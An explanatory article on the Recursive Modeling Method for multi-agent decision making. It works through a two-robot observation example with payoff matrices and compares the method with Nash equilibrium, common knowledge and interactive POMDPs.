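# Recursive modelling of other agents: Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's Recursive Modeling Method and its successors

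## What problem does recursive modelling solve, and where did it come from?

Recursive modelling is a way for an agent to choose an action when the result also depends on other agents that are trying to predict what it will do. An agent can be anything that chooses, such as a robot, a program or a person. The agent builds a model of each of the others, which can include what they believe about it, what they believe it believes about them, and so on. It then picks the action that does best against the behaviour it has predicted. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz, Edmund Durfee and David Wehe gave the idea a definite form in artificial intelligence in 1991, when they introduced the Recursive Modeling Method (RMM). Its main successor, the interactive POMDP, followed in 2005.

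A small example shows why an agent would need such a thing. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, describe two robots, R1 and R2, on a joint mission to gather information. R1 knows of two observation points. An observation from point P1 is worth 2 and one from P2 is worth 4. P1 is closer to R1 and P2 is closer to R2, and a robot pays 1 to reach its nearer point and 2 to reach the farther one. Each robot can make a single observation. Each benefits from everything the pair collects but pays only for its own travel, and a second look from the same point adds nothing. The robots do not communicate. R1's payoffs are then:

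| R1's action | R2 goes to P1 | R2 goes to P2 | R2 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to P1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Go to P2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The 5 in the top row, for instance, is the value of both observations (2 + 4) minus R1's travel cost of 1. No row is best in every column, so R1 cannot choose well without some forecast of R2. R2 has the same difficulty, because it would prefer to take P2 if R1 is going to P1 and to keep away from P2 if R1 is going there. To forecast R2's choice, R1 therefore has to consider what R2 expects R1 to do.

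### The basic terms

A table like this one is called a *payoff matrix*. It gives an agent's payoff, or how much the agent values the outcome, for every combination of actions by all the agents. It doesn't show what the other agents are likely to do, which is what recursive modelling tries to predict.

An agent that is unsure what will happen can compare its options by *expected utility*, the average of an action's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose R1 has ruled out R2 driving to P1, and gives probability q to R2 going to P2 and 1 − q to R2 staying put. Going to P1 then has an expected utility of 5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Going to P2 is worth 2 whatever q is, and staying put is worth 4q, which is always less than going to P1. So R1 should drive to P1 if q is above one quarter and to P2 if it is below.

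Gmytrasiewicz (2002), in *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory*, gives the standard argument for averaging rather than, say, planning for the worst. If an agent's beliefs obey the axioms of probability and its preferences obey the axioms of utility theory, it should maximise expected utility. Some authors doubt the axioms, as Gmytrasiewicz acknowledges in a footnote, but RMM takes them as given.

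An agent's *best response* to a prediction of what the others will do is the action with the highest expected utility given that prediction. R1's best response is P1 if it is sure that R2 is going to P2, but P2 if q is 0.1. R1's choice therefore depends on q, which the payoff matrix does not specify.

### The regress, and two ways out of it

To find q, R1 has to look at the situation from R2's side. If R2 expects R1 to go to P1, its best response is to go to P2, which brings it 5. If R2 expects R1 to go to P2, its best response is to go to P1 or stay put, either of which brings it 4, while going to P2 brings it 3. So R2's choice depends on its forecast of R1. If R2 reasons as R1 does, that forecast depends on what R2 thinks R1 expects R2 to do, which depends on what R2 thinks R1 thinks R2 expects R1 to do, and there is no obvious place to stop. People summarise this regress as "I think that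 you think that I think".

Repeating this loop doesn't settle what R2 will do, because the loop returns whichever prediction it starts with. If the starting guess is that R2 will go to P2, R1 goes to P1, and an R2 that foresees this goes to P2, as guessed. If the starting guess is that R2 will stay put, R1 goes to P2, and an R2 that foresees this gains nothing by moving, since a trip to P1 would add 2 in information and cost 2 in travel.

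Classical game theory deals with the regress by looking for combinations of choices that are consistent with one another, rather than for a starting point. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per agent, each of which is a best response to the others. It is a fixed point, meaning that if every agent's strategy is replaced with a best response to the rest, the strategies can stay the same. If both robots know about both points, R1 at P1 with R2 at P2 is one equilibrium, and R1 at P2 with R2 at P1 is another. Gmytrasiewicz counts these two, but the payoffs above also give a third, R1 at P2 with R2 idle, because R2 gets 4 whether it moves or not. The game theorist Roger Myerson, whom Gmytrasiewicz quotes, compares the procedure to solving "a system of simultaneous equations in several unknowns".

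The usual justification for expecting two robots that cannot talk to end up at such a point assumes *common knowledge* of the game and of the players' rationality. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a strong assumption. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed that agents whose messages can get lost, or take an uncertain time to arrive, cannot reach common knowledge in finite time unless they are willing to assume they know more than they do. Some theorists reply that agents in plain sight of each other have common knowledge automatically. Gmytrasiewicz finds this reply intuitive but hard to formalise, and treats the question as open.

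There are trees between R2 and P2, so R2 may not know that P2 exists, in which case the two robots are reasoning about different games. Game theorists handle this kind of missing information with *types*, which John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. A player's type is all of its private information that bears on its decision, including its beliefs about the other players' types. An R2 that can see P2 and an R2 that cannot are two types, and R1 can assign a probability to each. Types make missing information tractable, but they don't end the regress, because every type includes beliefs about other players' types, which include beliefs about types in turn.

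RMM instead models the problem from the viewpoint of a single agent, here R1, using only what that agent knows. R1 writes down its own payoffs, then what it knows about R2's payoffs, then what it knows about R2's picture of R1, and so on until it has nothing left to write. The number of layers is the *nesting depth*. R1 then predicts behaviour at the deepest layer, uses that to predict behaviour one layer up, and continues until it reaches its own decision. Myerson describes the general approach in the same order, with a player first predicting what the others will do and then solving its own problem. Game theorists call this the decision-theoretic approach, and Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey had argued for it in 1982.

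The argument that the nesting of models must end is that real agents have no practical means of acquiring an infinite amount of information. At the depth where an agent's information runs out, RMM represents its ignorance by giving every action of the modelled agent equal probability. In the example, the nesting ends quickly because R1 knows that R2 has nothing on which to base a forecast of R1.

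RMM gives R1 a definite recommendation without assuming any common knowledge, and R1 can act on it even if R2 is confused, badly informed or not paying attention. But the recommendation is only as good as R1's models. Nothing in the procedure ensures that R2 will behave as R1 predicted, whereas in an equilibrium everyone's expectations are correct. The premise about information is also open to doubt. People do seem to take in some endlessly nested facts at a glance, as when two of them look at the same object and at each other. If that impression is right, a finite mind can hold infinitely nested knowledge in some compact form. That possibility doesn't show, though, that robots in a reactor, the kind of agents RMM was meant for, have such knowledge.

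### The intentional stance

So far R1 has modelled R2 as something that has desires and beliefs and acts on them. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee base this approach on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that there are several ways to predict how a thing will behave. Someone who takes the *physical stance* uses the thing's physical state and the laws of nature, as with a bouncing ball. Someone who takes the *design stance* uses what the parts are for, as with the components of a circuit board. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it believes and prefers, and predicts that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and preferences.

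The stance appeals to engineers because it is a method of prediction. R1 need not decide whether R2 really has beliefs, only whether treating it as if it had them gives good forecasts. *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 1995) turns the stance into a calculation by defining an agent's intention as the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs and preferences. The stance by itself gives no forecast when several actions are equally good, as they are for R2 when it expects R1 at P2. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee therefore spread the probability evenly over the tied actions.

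Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also keep the other two stances. From a distance, R1 might not be able to tell whether the object beside the trees is a robot or a piece of furniture, and if it is furniture, R1 should predict that it will stay where it is. RMM therefore lets an agent hold both *intentional models*, which treat the other as maximising expected utility with its own payoffs and beliefs, and *sub-intentional models*, which predict its behaviour without treating it as rational. Standard game theory has no direct counterpart to the second kind. In *Recursively modeling other agents for decision making* (2020), a retrospective written nearly thirty years after the first papers, Doshi, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee still name the intentional stance as part of the work's formal basis, alongside the human habit of explaining actions by beliefs and intentions, which psychologists call theory of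 mind.

### From reactor robots to interactive POMDPs

The method came out of distributed AI, which studied how several computational agents can work on problems together. Much of that research started with a shared problem and looked at how to divide it up. In the Contract Net protocol, for example, an agent that needs help announces a task, collects bids from other agents and awards the work to the most suitable bidder. The protocol relies on every agent wanting to help, which critics named the benevolence assumption. Durfee's 1992 survey, *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, contrasts this with research that starts with an individual agent and studies how it should act, coordinate and communicate among others, given its own goals. Durfee places the 1991 work with Gmytrasiewicz and Wehe in this second group. The survey also mentions a less demanding strategy,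 which is to treat other agents as sources of noise and not try to coordinate with them. Later recursive models kept that strategy as their bottom level.

The method was first applied to coordinating robots in a nuclear reactor. Agents at a hazardous site may need to manage without a protocol, since an emergency may damage their communications and leave them with different views of the scene. Two conference papers appeared in 1991. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Coordinating Multiagent Interactions* appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. *The Utility of Communication in Coordinating Intelligent Agents* (Gmytrasiewicz, Durfee and Wehe, 1991) used recursive models to calculate a message's value to its sender, allowing for the chance that the channel might lose it.

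AI researchers were writing about nested beliefs before Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) lists the pair's 1991 work among the early models of recursive reasoning, along with a 1986 paper by Yorick Wilks and Afzal Ballim. Also in 1991, the logicians Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi published a formal treatment of nested knowledge, including the case of an agent whose knowledge stops at some finite level. As Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee point out, that treatment gave the agent no procedure for using its knowledge to decide what to do. RMM's distinctive contribution was to combine nested beliefs with decision-making, so that every layer of belief feeds into a choice of action.

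Gmytrasiewicz developed the approach in a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, *A decision-theoretic model of coordination and communication in autonomous systems* (1992). Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee wrote in 1995 that the first formulation passed over crucial details and used ad hoc devices to escape circular reasoning at deeper levels of modelling. Their paper that year replaced those devices with the rule that the nesting of models ends where the agent's information runs out, and gave the first rigorous definition of the whole structure. *Rational coordination in multi-agent environments* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 2000) is a journal-length account of the mature method, and the 2001 article with the two robots does the same for communication.

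RMM handles one decision at a time and has no built-in account of how today's action changes tomorrow's situation. In 2002 Gmytrasiewicz sketched a way to fix this by starting from Markov decision processes, the standard mathematics of acting step by step under uncertainty, and adding models of other agents to the description of the world. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) developed the finished version in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. They began with the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one agent acts over time in a world it can observe only imperfectly and keeps updating the probabilities it assigns to the world's possible states. In their *interactive POMDP* (I-POMDP), the state includes models of the other agents as well as the physical facts, so the agent updates its beliefs about other agents by the same rule it uses for everything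 else.

I-POMDPs kept RMM's finite nesting, but for a different reason. In RMM, nesting stops when the agent has no more information to add. An I-POMDP can in principle nest forever, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit it to a finite depth because a computer can generally only approximate the solution of the unlimited version.

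## How does the Recursive Modeling Method represent other agents and choose an action?

RMM consists of a representation of what the deciding agent knows and a procedure for choosing an action from that representation. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's exact definitions from 1995 build on one another, starting with the payoff matrix.

### The payoff matrix

Formally, a payoff matrix is a triple (R, A, U). R is the set of all agents whose decisions affect the matrix's owner, including the owner. A gives the actions open to each of those agents. U is a function that gives the owner's numerical payoff for every combination of actions, one action per agent. With two agents, the matrix is a table like the earlier one for R1. A third agent adds a third dimension. With n agents and m actions each, the matrix has m to the power n entries, so three robots with three options each give 27 entries and six robots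 give 729.

An action can be a single movement, a detailed plan, a whole strategy with contingencies, or doing nothing. In the robot example, "go to P1" includes driving there and making an observation. Durfee, Gmytrasiewicz and Rosenschein (1994), in *The Utility of Embedded Communications*, use the same example and point out that R1 could in principle list every detailed plan for each option. Using coarse options reduces the computation needed to decide, ideally without making the decision worse.

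The payoffs have to be quantities, not just a ranking, because the agent averages them. The axioms of utility theory guarantee that such numbers exist, but the numbers come from outside RMM. In Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's 2001 account, a planning program proposes possible actions, and the agent compiles the matrix from these and the facts in its general knowledge base. RMM therefore takes as given how much an observation adds to a payoff and how much a trip subtracts from it, and it does not correct either amount if R1 has misjudged it.

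### Models inside models

A *recursive model structure* pairs an agent's payoff matrix with a recursive model of the other agents. The recursive model is a list of alternative hypotheses about them. The agent assigns each hypothesis a *modelling probability*, the probability that it is correct, and these probabilities add up to 1. For example, R1 can have one hypothesis in which R2 knows about P2 and another in which it doesn't. If there are several other agents, each hypothesis contains one model of each.

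An intentional model of R2 is itself a recursive model structure. It contains the payoff matrix that R1 attributes to R2 and the recursive model that R1 thinks R2 is using, which may contain a model of R1, and so on. Vidal and Durfee (1994) point out in *RMM's Solution Concept and the Equilibrium Point Solution* that every matrix in the hierarchy could be different, because a player may believe that its opponent is mistaken about its payoffs.

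A sub-intentional model gives a probability for each of the modelled agent's actions. RMM uses only these probabilities from the model, and any suitable technique can produce them.

Where RMM has no further information about an agent, it uses a *no-information model*, which assigns an equal probability of 1/k to each of the agent's k actions. The value of k can vary between branches because different hypotheses may give the agent different numbers of actions.

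An intentional model always leads to another layer, so a branch can end only in a sub-intentional or a no-information model. The no-information model can represent two different states of ignorance, which Gmytrasiewicz distinguishes in the notation. R1 may know that R2 has no basis for predicting what R1 will do, or R1 may not know what R2 expects, in which case R2 could have a definite expectation. The robot example below shows how much this distinction matters.

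### From models to predictions

R1 now has to turn its models of R2 into probabilities for R2's actions, which Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee call *intentional probabilities*. These measure R1's confidence that R2 will take a particular action, whereas modelling probabilities measure R1's confidence in a description of R2.

If R1 has several models of R2, it averages their predictions:

prob(b) = w₁ × prob(b | M₁) + … + wₖ × prob(b | Mₖ)

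Here b is one of R2's actions, M₁ to Mₖ are the alternative models, w₁ to wₖ are their modelling probabilities, and prob(b | M₁) is the probability that R2 will do b if M₁ is correct. Suppose R1 thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the object by the trees is a piece of furniture, which will certainly stay put, and a 0.8 chance that it is a robot that is equally likely to go to P2 or stay put. The probability that the object goes to P2 is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability that it stays put is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

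With a prediction for every other agent, R1 can compute the expected utility of each of its own actions. If R1 is agent 1 and the others are agents 2 to n, the formula is:

EU(a) = Σ prob₂(b₂) × … × probₙ(bₙ) × u(a, b₂, …, bₙ)

The sum runs over every combination of actions b₂ to bₙ that the others could take. Each term is R1's payoff for that combination, multiplied by the probability that the combination occurs.

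Multiplying the separate probabilities assumes that the other agents act independently. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee justify this by saying that autonomous agents should act independently. That is reasonable for the act of choosing, but R1 can be uncertain about something that affects several agents at once. Suppose a third robot, R3, is beside R2 behind the same trees, and that with probability 0.1 the foliage is thin enough for both to see P2 and go there, and otherwise neither can. The recursive model can express this belief because each hypothesis covers all the other agents together. But the formulas average the predictions for each robot separately, which gives R2 and R3 each a 0.1 chance of going to P2, and then multiply, which makes the chance of both going 0.01 instead of 0.1. Computing R1's expected utility under each hypothesis and then averaging the results avoids this error. With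 only one other agent, as in the published example, both methods give the same answer.

For an intentional model, R1 applies the expected-utility formula from R2's point of view, using the payoffs and predictions it attributes to R2. If one action is best, R1 predicts it with probability 1. If several actions tie for best, R1 divides the probability evenly among them.

The rule for ties can decide the result, as a small game from Vidal and Durfee shows. Player A chooses a or b and player B chooses c or d. A gets 1 for a and d or for b and c, and otherwise 0. B gets 2 for a and c, 1 for b and d, and otherwise 0, so each player scores only when the other gets 0. Vidal and Durfee give A a hierarchy of four layers: A's matrix, then B's, then A's again, and equal probabilities for B's actions at the bottom. The A in the third layer expects c and d with equal probability, so a and b are both worth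 0.5, and the tie rule gives each probability one half. B then expects 1 on average from c and 0.5 from d, and chooses c, so the real A chooses b. If the tie rule had always picked b, B would have chosen d and the real A would have chosen a. One extra layer of modelling also changes the answer to a, so in a game like this the recommendation depends heavily on where the nesting stops.

Earlier versions of RMM dealt with such reversals by averaging the conflicting answers or by assigning some probability to inferior actions in deep layers. Vidal and Durfee showed mathematically why the second method was unreliable and argued that RMM should explicitly represent uncertainty about the depth of knowledge. In the 1995 version, an agent can represent this uncertainty with alternative models that end at different depths.

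### Solving the structure from the bottom up

The procedure works upwards from the no-information and sub-intentional models at the ends of the branches. At each layer, it averages over the alternative models and passes the result up to the next layer.

Gmytrasiewicz describes this as dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by first solving the smaller problems it contains. This works when the problem has *optimal substructure*, meaning that the best solution to the whole can be built from the best solutions to its parts. In RMM the parts are the other agents' decisions. To choose its action, R1 needs to know only what R2 will do. To work that out, it needs only its model of R2's decision problem, and nothing from higher levels. Because the calculation runs in one direction, it always finishes, and it gives a single recommendation unless several of the deciding agent's own actions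 tie for best.

This works only if the structure is finite, which Gmytrasiewicz states as an assumption. Dynamic programming usually saves work by reusing solutions to subproblems, but in RMM it can do so only if the same model occurs more than once in the structure. If all the branches differ, the procedure has to solve every one, and the number of branches can grow quickly with the number of agents and layers.

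### The two robots, worked through

In the robot example, the top layer is R1's own payoff matrix, shown earlier, in which an observation is worth 2 from P1 and 4 from P2.

The middle layer contains two intentional models of R2, because R1 doesn't know whether R2 can see P2 through the trees. Based on what it knows about R2's sensors and the density of the foliage, R1 assigns a probability of 0.1 that R2 can see P2 and 0.9 that R2 is unaware of it. Durfee and colleagues add that R2 could be unaware of P2 only if it lacks an accurate and complete map or cannot find its own position on the map.

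An R2 that doesn't know about P2 has only two options, and thinks that R1 has only two. Its payoffs, as R1 models them, are:

| R2's action | R1 goes to P1 | R1 stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Go to P1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay put | 2 | 0 |

Going to P1 lowers R2's payoff by 2, which is also the value of an observation from there, so R2 ends up with 0 whether or not R1 goes there too. If R2 stays put and R1 goes to P1, R2 gets the information without making the trip, for a payoff of 2.

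The payoffs of an R2 that does know about P2 are:

| R2's action | R1 goes to P1 | R1 goes to P2 | R1 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to P1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Go to P2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Stay put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

R1 works out these entries as it did its own, but with R2's travel costs of 2 for P1 and 1 for P2.

The bottom layer contains no-information models of R1. In the branch where R2 is unaware of P2, R1 has two possible actions from R2's point of view, and each gets probability 1/2. In the other branch, R1 has three, and each gets 1/3.

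The solution starts there. If R2 is unaware of P2, it expects 0 from going to P1 and ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 from staying put, so it stays put. If R2 knows about P2, it expects (0 + 4 + 0)/3 = 4/3 from going to P1, (5 + 3 + 3)/3 = 11/3 from going to P2 and (2 + 4 + 0)/3 = 2 from staying put, so it goes to P2.

R1 combines the two predictions. R2 never goes to P1, goes to P2 with probability 0.1 and stays put with probability 0.9. Applying these probabilities to the rows of R1's own matrix gives:

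- Go to P1: 0 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4
- Go to P2: 0 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2
- Stay put: 0 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4

R1 therefore goes to P2. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee write that R2 "is so unlikely to go to P2 that R1 should go there itself". R1 is certain of a payoff of 2 at P2, whether R2 joins it there or stays put. Going to P1 would yield 5 if R2 goes to P2 but only 1 if it doesn't.

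There is still a one in ten chance that both robots drive to P2. They would then collect information worth 4 at a total travel cost of 3, when they could have collected 6 at a cost of 2. RMM finds the best action given what R1 knows, which sometimes isn't the best in hindsight.

### How much the bottom layer matters here

The example's result doesn't depend much on the equal probabilities at the bottom. If R2 knows about P2, staying put is at least as good for it as going to P1 whatever R1 does, so it only has to choose between going to P2 and staying put. R2 gains 3 by going to P2 if R1 goes to P1 or stays put, and loses 1 if R1 also goes to P2. Going is therefore worthwhile unless R2 thinks R1 will go to P2 with a probability of at least 3/4, which is far above the 1/3 in the no-information model.

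In this example, R1 makes the same choice whether the model represents R2's ignorance or R1's own. The calculation above assumes R1 knows that R2 has no basis for a forecast. Suppose instead that R1 doesn't know what R2 expects, and treats every possible forecast by R2 as equally likely. In 1/16 of those forecasts, R2 puts the probability that R1 goes to P2 above 3/4. An R2 that knows about P2 then goes there with probability 15/16 instead of 1. R1's expected utilities become about 1.38, 2 and 0.38, so it still goes to P2.

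R1 would also make the same choice if R2 reasoned more deeply. Suppose an R2 that can see P2 also knows how R1 reasons, and knows that R1 thinks R2 probably can't see P2. That R2 would predict that R1 is going to P2, so its best responses would be going to P1 and staying put, which are equally good. By the tie rule, R1 would expect this R2 to do each half the time. R1's overall prediction would be 0.05 for P1 and 0.95 for staying put, and its expected utilities would be 1 for going to P1, 2.1 for going to P2 and 0.1 for staying put. The two extra layers of modelling completely change R1's prediction about R2 but not R1's decision. The best choice is much more sensitive to extra layers in the game that Vidal and Durfee describe, because its players want opposite things, whereas both robots do well if they go to different points.

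### Changing R1's estimate of R2

Let p be the probability that R2 can see P2. Since R2 goes to P2 if it can see it and stays put otherwise, p is also the probability that R2 goes to P2. R1's expected utilities are therefore 1 + 4p, 2 and 4p, as before:

| p | Go to P1 | Go to P2 | Stay put | R1's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | P2 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.4 | P2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 | P1 or P2 |
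| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | P1 |
| 0.99 | 4.96 | 2 | 3.96 | P1 |

Durfee and colleagues worked out the last row for a version of the example in which a single tree stands between R2 and P2, so R2 almost certainly sees P2.

R1 only needs to know whether p is above or below 0.25. An error in estimating p changes R1's choice only if it crosses that threshold, and a small error that does so lowers R1's expected payoff only slightly. If p is really 0.3 and R1 estimates it as 0.2, R1 goes to P2 and gets an expected payoff of 2 instead of 2.2.

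R1 could do much worse if it had no model of R2. If it gave each of R2's three actions a probability of 1/3, it would expect 7/3 from going to P1, 8/3 from going to P2 and 2 from staying put. It would therefore go to P2 no matter how thin the trees were. That is the right choice for p below 0.25, but at p = 0.99 it brings R1 only 2 instead of 4.96.

R1's estimate of R2's payoffs matters as much as its estimate of what R2 can see. Durfee and colleagues also consider a variant in which an observation from P2 is worth 4 to R1 and nothing to R2. If R2 knows about P2 and assigns the same equal probabilities to R1's actions, it expects 0 from going to P1, −1/3 from going to P2 and 2/3 from staying put. R2 therefore stays put whether or not it knows about P2, so p no longer affects R1's calculation. R1 goes to P2 for a payoff of 2 even if the trees are gone.

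### Coordination without messages or conventions

Gmytrasiewicz defines an agent as coordinating with others if it takes their anticipated actions into account when choosing its own. By this definition, R1 can coordinate with R2 without sending a message, even if R2 doesn't know that R1 exists.

A designer could instead give both robots a convention, such as "go to the nearest observation point you know about". Following it takes no deliberation, and if both robots can see both points, it sends R1 to P1 and R2 to P2, the ideal arrangement. But the convention doesn't account for the trees. If R2 is unaware of P2, both robots go to P1 and neither observes from P2, the better point. At p = 0.1, R1's expected payoff is 1.4 under the convention and 2 under RMM. At p = 0.99, both give 4.96. Gmytrasiewicz doesn't object to conventions or protocols, and notes that an agent whose protocol fixes its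 action has nothing to deliberate about. RMM is for cases where no protocol applies or where the protocol leaves several options open.

Although R1 maximises only its own payoff, its choice is also best for the mission in this example. The mission's total payoff is the value of the information, counted once, minus both robots' travel costs, so it differs from R1's payoff only by R2's travel cost. R1 can't affect that cost, because R2 decides without knowing R1's decision. This agreement results from the payoffs rather than the method, which R1 would also use to pursue a private interest in one of the points.

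The method also doesn't guarantee that two agents using it will coordinate. Suppose R1 thinks there is a 0.5 chance that R2 can see P2, so R1 heads for P1 and leaves P2 to R2. R2 can see P2, but thinks R1 puts that chance at only 0.1. R2 then predicts that R1 will go to P2, and either goes to P1 or stays put. Neither robot observes from P2, and R1 gets a payoff of 1 instead of a possible 5. Both robots solved their structures correctly, but R2 was wrong about R1's estimate of the chance that R2 can see P2.

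## Why not simply compute an equilibrium?

Two robots that both use RMM can fail to coordinate because one of them is wrong about what the other expects, a mistake that can't happen in a Nash equilibrium. A designer might therefore compute an equilibrium of the robots' game and have each robot play its part, instead of using nested models. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee decided against this, partly for reasons that go back to a dispute over game theory in the early 1980s.

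### Predicting the others first

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treated probability as a person's degree of belief. On this view, a player should assign probabilities to what the other players will do, just as a farmer does to the weather, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. No rule of rational belief fixes these probabilities. Whether an opponent is rational, and whether it thinks the player is rational, are questions of fact. Two players can follow this advice perfectly without their choices forming a Nash equilibrium.

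Kadane and Larkey argued that some of game theory's main distinctions then lose their importance, such as the one between two-player and many-player games. Whether a game is played once or repeatedly matters more, presumably because a player who has watched an opponent has better grounds for its probabilities.

RMM follows this approach, but Kadane and Larkey's player can get its probabilities from anywhere, while R1 derives its forecast of R2 from R2's payoffs and beliefs. R1 still has to supply the modelling probabilities and an assumption for the end of each branch.

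Gmytrasiewicz makes two objections to using equilibrium to guide action. First, a game may have several equilibria, and the theory doesn't specify which one an agent should play. Second, an equilibrium strategy is a best response only if the others play their equilibrium strategies, so it doesn't help an agent whose partners do something else. Gmytrasiewicz cites the game theorist Ken Binmore, who attributed the first problem to the habit of studying equilibria without the process that leads players to them. Binmore compared this to asking which root of a quadratic equation is the right one without knowing the problem the equation came from.

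### The equilibria of the robot game

Suppose there are no trees, so R2 certainly sees P2, and both robots know all the payoffs. In each cell of this table, R1's payoff comes first and R2's second, and the equilibria in which neither robot chooses at random are in bold:

| | R2 goes to P1 | R2 goes to P2 | R2 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 goes to P1 | 1, 0 | **5, 5** | 1, 2 |
| R1 goes to P2 | **4, 4** | 2, 3 | **2, 4** |
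| R1 stays put | 2, 0 | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |

Besides the two divisions of the points that Gmytrasiewicz counted, the table shows a third equilibrium, in which R1 goes to P2 and R2 stays put. If anything, this equilibrium is more robust than the one in which R2 goes to P1. Staying put is never worse for R2 than going to P1, and it is better if R1 goes to P1, so R2 would stay put if it had the slightest suspicion that R1 might go there.

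The game has more equilibria if the robots can choose at random. In some, R1 goes to P2 and R2 mixes going to P1 and staying put in any proportions. In another, R1 goes to P1 with probability 1/4 and to P2 with probability 3/4, while R2 goes to P2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays put. R1's expected payoff is then only 2, and R2's is 3.5.

Having several equilibria does little harm here, because one is better for both robots than any other. A designer could add a rule that agents play such an equilibrium whenever there is one. The rule isn't part of Nash's definition, and it doesn't always pick out a single equilibrium. If both points were at distance 1 from both robots, either division of the points would give each robot a payoff of 5. Gmytrasiewicz also describes two anti-aircraft batteries with three interceptors each, facing six missiles. There are 20 ways to divide the missiles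 equally, and all 20 are equilibria if a first shot at any missile is worth more than a second shot at another.

RMM does give R1 a single answer in the game without trees. R1 predicts that R2 will go to P2, as before, and goes to P1. But suppose R2 builds the same kind of structure from its own side, with equal probabilities for its own actions at the bottom. It then predicts that R1 will go to P2, which is R1's best choice against equal probabilities. R2's best responses are to go to P1 or stay put. So R1 drives to P1, and R2 either joins it there or doesn't move. R1 gets 1 instead of the 5 it expected, and R2 gets 0 or 2. Each robot has chosen its part in an equilibrium, but they have chosen different equilibria. RMM therefore doesn't remove the problem of selecting an equilibrium, because the selection still depends on the bottom layer of each robot's own structure.

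In the published version of the example, which includes the trees, the problem doesn't arise. An R2 that is unaware of P2 stays put. If R1 assigns probability p to R2 seeing P2, going to P2 gives R1 an expected payoff of at least 2, whatever an R2 that sees P2 does, while going to P1 gives at most 1 + 4p. So for any p below 0.25, R1 goes to P2 in every equilibrium. At p = 0.1, equilibrium analysis and RMM recommend the same action for R1, although they predict different actions for an R2 that sees P2.

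### When the other agent departs from the equilibrium

Suppose R1 has settled on the best equilibrium and is about to leave for P1 when it notices R2's wheels spinning in mud. It now thinks there is a 0.8 chance that R2 won't move. Going to P1 is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, and going to P2 is worth 2, so R1 should go to P2 instead. An equilibrium computed beforehand does not take this evidence into account. In RMM, R1 raises the probability of a sub-intentional model of R2 as an object stuck in the mud.

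A game theorist would reasonably reply that R1 should now solve a different game, in which R2 may or may not be stuck. But finding an equilibrium of that game requires R1's belief about whether R2 is stuck, R2's belief about R1's belief, and so on. The usual way to supply these beliefs is to assume that the description of the game is common knowledge.

### Common knowledge over a bad radio

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee doubted that agents could have common knowledge, relying mainly on Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). The paper analyses a puzzle about two generals camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may be captured on the way. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing that the message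 arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. B now won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that, and so on.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee that the generals attack together, even if every message arrives. Suppose some plan has them attack after k + 1 deliveries. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees a joint attack, the other general must attack even if that message is lost, so k deliveries would have been enough. Repeating the argument shows that the generals would attack without any messages, but without messages they have no plan to attack.

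Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to common knowledge. They prove that under any correct plan, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that if messages can always get lost, sending them creates no common knowledge that would not have arisen without them, so generals who follow a correct plan never attack.

The theorem limits what messages can add, but agents can have common knowledge from other sources. If the robots share a clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Facts that designers build into every machine before the mission can also be common knowledge, as the meaning of a red light is among licensed drivers. The theorem applies to what the robots learn separately after they arrive, such as what R2 can see through the trees.

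The generals' problem also requires a guarantee. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) discuss two ways around the result, modelling the world in less detail and demanding less from coordination. An agent that maximises expected utility already demands less. R1 doesn't have to be certain that R2 is going to P2 before it sets off for P1, because a probability above 1/4 is enough. Robots with a poor radio can therefore coordinate well most of the time, even though they can't achieve common knowledge.

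### What players must know to be in equilibrium

An equilibrium also needs less common knowledge than Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee supposed. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Aumann and Brandenburger gave conditions much weaker than the usual assumption that the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge. Both had earlier written that the game must be common knowledge, a claim they retracted in this paper.

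Their simplest result nearly restates the definition of Nash equilibrium. If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium, even if no player knows that the others are rational.

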